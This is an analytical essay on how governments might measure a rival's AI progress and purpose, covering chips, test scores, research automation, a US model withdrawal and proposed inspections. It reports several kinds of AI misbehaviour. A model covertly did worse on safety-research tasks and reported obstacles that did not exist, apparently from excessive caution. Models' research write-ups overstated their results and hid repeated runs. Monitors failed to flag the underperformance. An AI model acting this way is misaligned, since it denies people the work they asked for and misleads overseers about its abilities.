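Before sabotaging a rival's AI project, a government would need to know how advanced the project was and what it was for. IAEA inspectors could often measure Iran's progress in kilograms of enriched uranium. AI progress has no comparable unit, and in 2026 even outsiders invited in by a leading company found it hard to say how close AI was to doing its own research.

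### Chips and electricity

Data centres are the easiest part of an AI project for a foreign government to see. Training an advanced model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips that only a few companies make. Scher and colleagues, whose draft treaty would ban large training runs, expect intelligence agencies to find the chips by combining supply records, electricity use, public information, inspections and whistleblowers.

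An analyst could roughly estimate a data centre's computing capacity from its power draw. If a site draws 100 megawatts and each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its cooling and its share of the other equipment, the site has power for about 70,000 chips. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, together they perform nearly 3 × 10¹⁹ a second and would pass the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about ten hours.

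An analyst can learn from this how much training the site could do, but not whether it is doing any. The same chips could be used all year to answer customers' questions, and Scher and colleagues think inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to verify what the chips were doing. A large data centre is even weaker evidence of purpose than a large enrichment plant, because any company that sells AI on a large scale needs one.

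Counting chips can also mislead observers about how fast a project is moving. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data in 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR concluded the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025. He writes that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. A foreign agency that tracked only Anthropic's chips could have missed the change.

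### Why AI has no kilogram

The IAEA's significant quantity is a rough figure, but it is based on physics. The amount of uranium-235 needed to sustain a chain reaction is the same in every country and does not shrink from year to year. Uranium enriched to 90% has few civilian uses, and if someone removes some of it, the inspectors' accounts no longer balance.

AI's closest equivalent is the number of operations used to train a model, which has none of these properties. Researchers keep finding ways to get a better model from the same number of operations. If their methods became twice as efficient every year, a training run at the treaty's limit three years from now would produce a model that would take eight times as many operations to train today. A finished model can also do more if its users give it better tools, more time or more copies of itself to work with.

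There is no level of AI capability that only a hostile government would want, because ordinary customers also want the best model they can afford. A thief who copies a model leaves the original in place, so its owner may never notice the theft.

### Test results

Test scores measure ability more directly than chips do. But companies choose which results to publish, and they don't release some of their best models. METR's evidence on Anthropic included three internal models that were better than any the public had seen. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at the public models could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise continued at its old rate. The internal models made that argument much harder to defend.

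Scores can overstate what a model can do. METR measures software tasks by how long a skilled person would need, and estimates the length of task a model can complete about half the time. Its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 to 270 hours depending on how it counted cheating, as Buntz (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*. OpenAI helped with the evaluation, including by giving METR access to the model's unedited reasoning, and OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve what METR published (METR, 2026). A foreign agency would have to interpret the same scores without seeing how the model got them.

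Scores can also be too low. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without telling the people it was working for. Researchers had noticed in August that Astra was abandoning working solutions and reporting obstacles that did not exist. According to the Chinese news report *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* (IT之家), they then built pairs of coding tasks that differed only in their names, comments and documentation, so that one version looked like safety research and the other like work on making AI more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and 16% in the other. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

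A tester who saw only the safety version would have underestimated Astra's ability by more than a third. Excluding the cases where Astra openly refused narrowed the gap only to five points, but the gap almost disappeared when OpenAI excluded every case where the model's reasoning contained even a brief ethical doubt. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, quotes OpenAI as saying that its monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment, and that in most sessions the reasoning showed no obvious decision to underperform.

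OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was trying to hide its abilities, and thought excessive caution was the simplest explanation for its score. Whatever the cause, the score understated Astra's abilities. A government that tested a stolen model for military uses might also underestimate it, because excessive caution could lower its score on those tasks too.

Even an accurate capability score would reveal little about a programme's purpose. A model that is good at finding software flaws is useful both to a bank that wants to fix them and to a spy agency that wants to exploit them.

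### Spending, staff and stolen papers

A company's spending on its own AI agents is a better clue to automated research than its total budget. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, up 62% in a month. At the 90th percentile the figure was $23,000. Researchers evidently find the agents useful, but spending doesn't measure what the research produces. Hiring figures are just as ambiguous. A company may stop hiring because AI is doing the work or because it is short of money.

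Staff opinions are not much better evidence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report assessing the risk from automated research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought the report's staff survey provided little evidence, partly because of its sample size and how Anthropic framed the questions.

Staffing may be weak evidence of a programme's purpose. OpenAI's researchers recorded 77% more working weeks on safety and alignment in September than in January. A rival could see the increase as a sign of caution, or as preparation for running a more dangerous system.

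An AI company's stolen internal records would be the best evidence of capability, because they could include the scores of unreleased models and show how the company had trained them. They might not reveal what a government planned to do. The Iranian archive contained a state's budgeted plan to build five bombs, but an AI company's papers would mostly describe products and research, and the company's government might not decide until much later whether to use the results against anyone. The leading companies already say publicly that they are building automated AI researchers, so a stolen memo confirming this would add little.

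### How close AI is to doing AI research

Hendrycks and colleagues would make fully autonomous AI research the trigger for sabotage. Several teams tested how close AI was to this in 2026.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to invent a new training method without human help. Each model had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access. Epoch AI compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent method by human researchers in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper that introduced this method.

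Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Fable 5 achieved 2%, effectively no improvement. On a generous reading Sol achieved 35%, but its method made training much slower and seems to have been copied from earlier techniques. Two newer models, whose training data probably included the human paper, did better but still fell short of the human method. This suggests that AI has trouble both having research ideas and carrying them out.

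Both models' write-ups also overstated their results. The models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and the write-ups mostly left this out. A foreign intelligence service that obtained either one would have read about a breakthrough that had not happened. In Iraq, American analysts had to worry about forged papers and lying defectors, but authentic internal documents like these could mislead analysts even if nobody intended to deceive a foreign government.

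Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to grade the results. In six days the agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions. OpenAI's internal figures also show uneven progress. Between March and October, its agents' estimated success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% to 46%. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run its models.

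These results are good evidence that fully autonomous AI research had not begun by the autumn of 2026. Yet METR's investigation of Anthropic suggests that AI was already speeding up research a great deal. The 11-week investigation included about 15 interviews and access to internal scores and training data. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI, according to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement).

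The findings are compatible, because people can work much faster with AI assistants that could not do the whole job alone. Anthropic told METR that most of the speed-up came from this kind of assistance. The proposed threshold could therefore miss large gains in speed. A laboratory could double its pace, and perhaps double it again, without ever reaching the fully autonomous research that a rival was waiting for.

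A government could instead set the threshold at a certain speed of AI progress, but it would have to measure that speed. Anthropic's own safety rules include such a threshold, which the company crosses when AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In August it said the speedup was less than twofold. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private numbers. The philosopher Toby Ord argued that the test scores were consistent with a factor of only 1.4, because one unusually large training run had probably caused a one-off jump. Anthropic has since said in a stock-market filing that it has crossed the threshold, partly because of what it expects from its next models.

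Ord's objection is reasonable when applied to the scores, but METR relied more on evidence that Anthropic removed from the public version. METR also admitted that its view of what might slow progress had changed several times as it received more information. A foreign intelligence service with a few stolen files would probably be much less certain, and it might not know which missing file would change its assessment.

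In January, *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, warned that existing evidence was insufficient to measure or forecast the automation of AI research, and that most of it came from patchy, voluntary disclosures by companies. In November, Kinniment and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities were also getting harder to measure.

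### A government acts against its own company

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls, which normally limit what companies may supply to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. One of them, Fable 5, was still unavailable to the public two weeks later, when OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to a small group of "trusted partners". Both of Anthropic's models returned on 1 July.

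The government's reasoning is hard to check. The Information reported that in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about its framework for testing models. Mowshowitz, in a commentary on *GPT-5.6* written while the order was in force, thought the White House had misunderstood Fable and which of its abilities were worrying. Critics also questioned the government's authority. An executive order that month had requested voluntary access to companies' models and stated that it imposed no licensing requirement, but Lawfare argued in October that the result was a licensing system in practice.

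A government can reasonably act on weaker evidence against a company at home than against another state. It can order the company to hand over records, and the company can challenge the order in court. If the government is wrong, it can reverse the decision within weeks, as it did here, and nobody has been killed. In one example of the decision rule for strikes, a government had to be 50% sure before it attacked. If acting does a tenth as much harm and provokes nobody, the same rule requires the government to be only 2.5% sure.

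This also makes it tempting to act on almost no evidence, and most of the harm from doing so falls on the company and its customers. Withdrawing a model from the public may not achieve much, because the company could still use it to build the next one.

The order may also have affected how other countries see American AI. A government that can switch off a company's best model within a day looks able to take it over as well. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) reports that Chinese military researchers had already treated Google DeepMind's successes as an extension of American state power.

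### What inspectors could confirm

A state could start reassuring its rivals by letting them check its chips. Under Scher and colleagues' proposed treaty, members would register existing chips and track new ones from the factory. Inspectors would visit the monitored sites until engineers developed tamper-resistant devices that could report what a chip was doing. Counting chips would not reveal better training methods, so the treaty would also restrict some research and rely on interviews and whistleblowers to enforce those restrictions.

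Patell and Guest explain that a rival would need to believe both that the AI systems it knows about cannot or will not help to attack it, and that there are no powerful systems it does not know about. To confirm that there are no hidden systems, inspectors might have to track large amounts of computing across the whole country, much as the IAEA has to look for undeclared enrichment plants. It is harder still to confirm that the known systems would not help in an attack, because anyone with a copy of a model can cheaply retrain it to do things it used to refuse. Inspectors would therefore also have to know that nobody had changed the model since they tested it.

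Evidence of AI capability is also hard to share because it may help rivals make faster progress. METR wrote a report of about 100 pages on its work at Anthropic, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing this evidence would risk giving others a "roadmap" for going faster (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). An IAEA inspector can weigh a cylinder of uranium without learning how to build a better centrifuge, but an inspector who finds out why a rival's model has improved may also learn how to copy it. States therefore have most reason to refuse the inspections that would reassure others most.

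### Promises about power a state does not yet have

Inspections can confirm what an AI system does now, but a rival also wants to know what the system's owner will do later. Patell and Guest consider how the United States could persuade its adversaries that it would not threaten their survival even if AI gave it the power to do so. They doubt that AI will ever give one state that much power. But fear of that outcome might still lead an adversary to start a preventive war, so they think the United States could protect itself by demonstrating restraint.

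An insincere government can give a private assurance as easily as a sincere one, so the assurance proves little. Political scientists therefore look for costly signals, which an insincere government would be less willing to send. The simplest kind is money spent in advance, but it does not work well here. Suppose avoiding a preventive war is worth 50 to any American government, and an aggressive government would gain another 100 by dominating its rival later. A restrained government would pay up to 50 for a gesture that prevented the war and an aggressive one up to 150, so the rival cannot tell from the payment which of them it faces.

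A penalty for breaking the promise is better, because it applies only to a government that breaks it. In this example the penalty would have to exceed 100. A public promise puts the government's reputation at stake, but American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and foreign governments would have little leverage over a country that no longer needed them. Patell and Guest also suggest placing assets in escrow, which the United States would forfeit if it broke its word. But a sum that seems enormous today might seem trivial to a country that AI had made many times richer. They call this the power shift problem. It is a version of the difficulty that Fearon and Powell found in any promise by a rising state, made worse by how much the state might gain.

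A stronger measure, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee, would make it impossible for the United States to use AI against its rivals in this way. Developers might remove dangerous abilities from their models, or train them to refuse such requests even from the American government. Nobody can yet do either reliably. A model might also invent something harmless-looking that people could turn into a weapon without its help, or help to build a successor that lacked the restriction. Developers could try to make each model pass the restriction on to its successors, but this would make it harder to correct a model that had learned the wrong goals.

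Changes of leader also weaken promises, because the president who makes one may not be in office when it has to be kept. Iran had seen this happen to the 2015 nuclear agreement. Patell and Guest call this the type shift problem, and add that the same leader may become more aggressive as dominance comes within reach. They think regular diplomacy can help by giving a rival fresh evidence of what the current leaders want.

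They are more hopeful about an uncertain rival, because the United States would only need to make it somewhat less afraid. Suppose a rival would attack if it saw more than a 30% chance that America would use AI to destroy it as an independent state. It thinks there is a 70% chance that AI can provide such power, a 70% chance that America will get it, and an 80% chance that America would then use it. The product is 39%. If costly signals and diplomacy reduced the last figure to 50%, the total would fall to about 25%, and the rival would not attack. But if AI progress later raised the first two figures to 90% each, the total would rise above 40%. Even without such progress, the total could return to 39% if the rival trusted a new president less.
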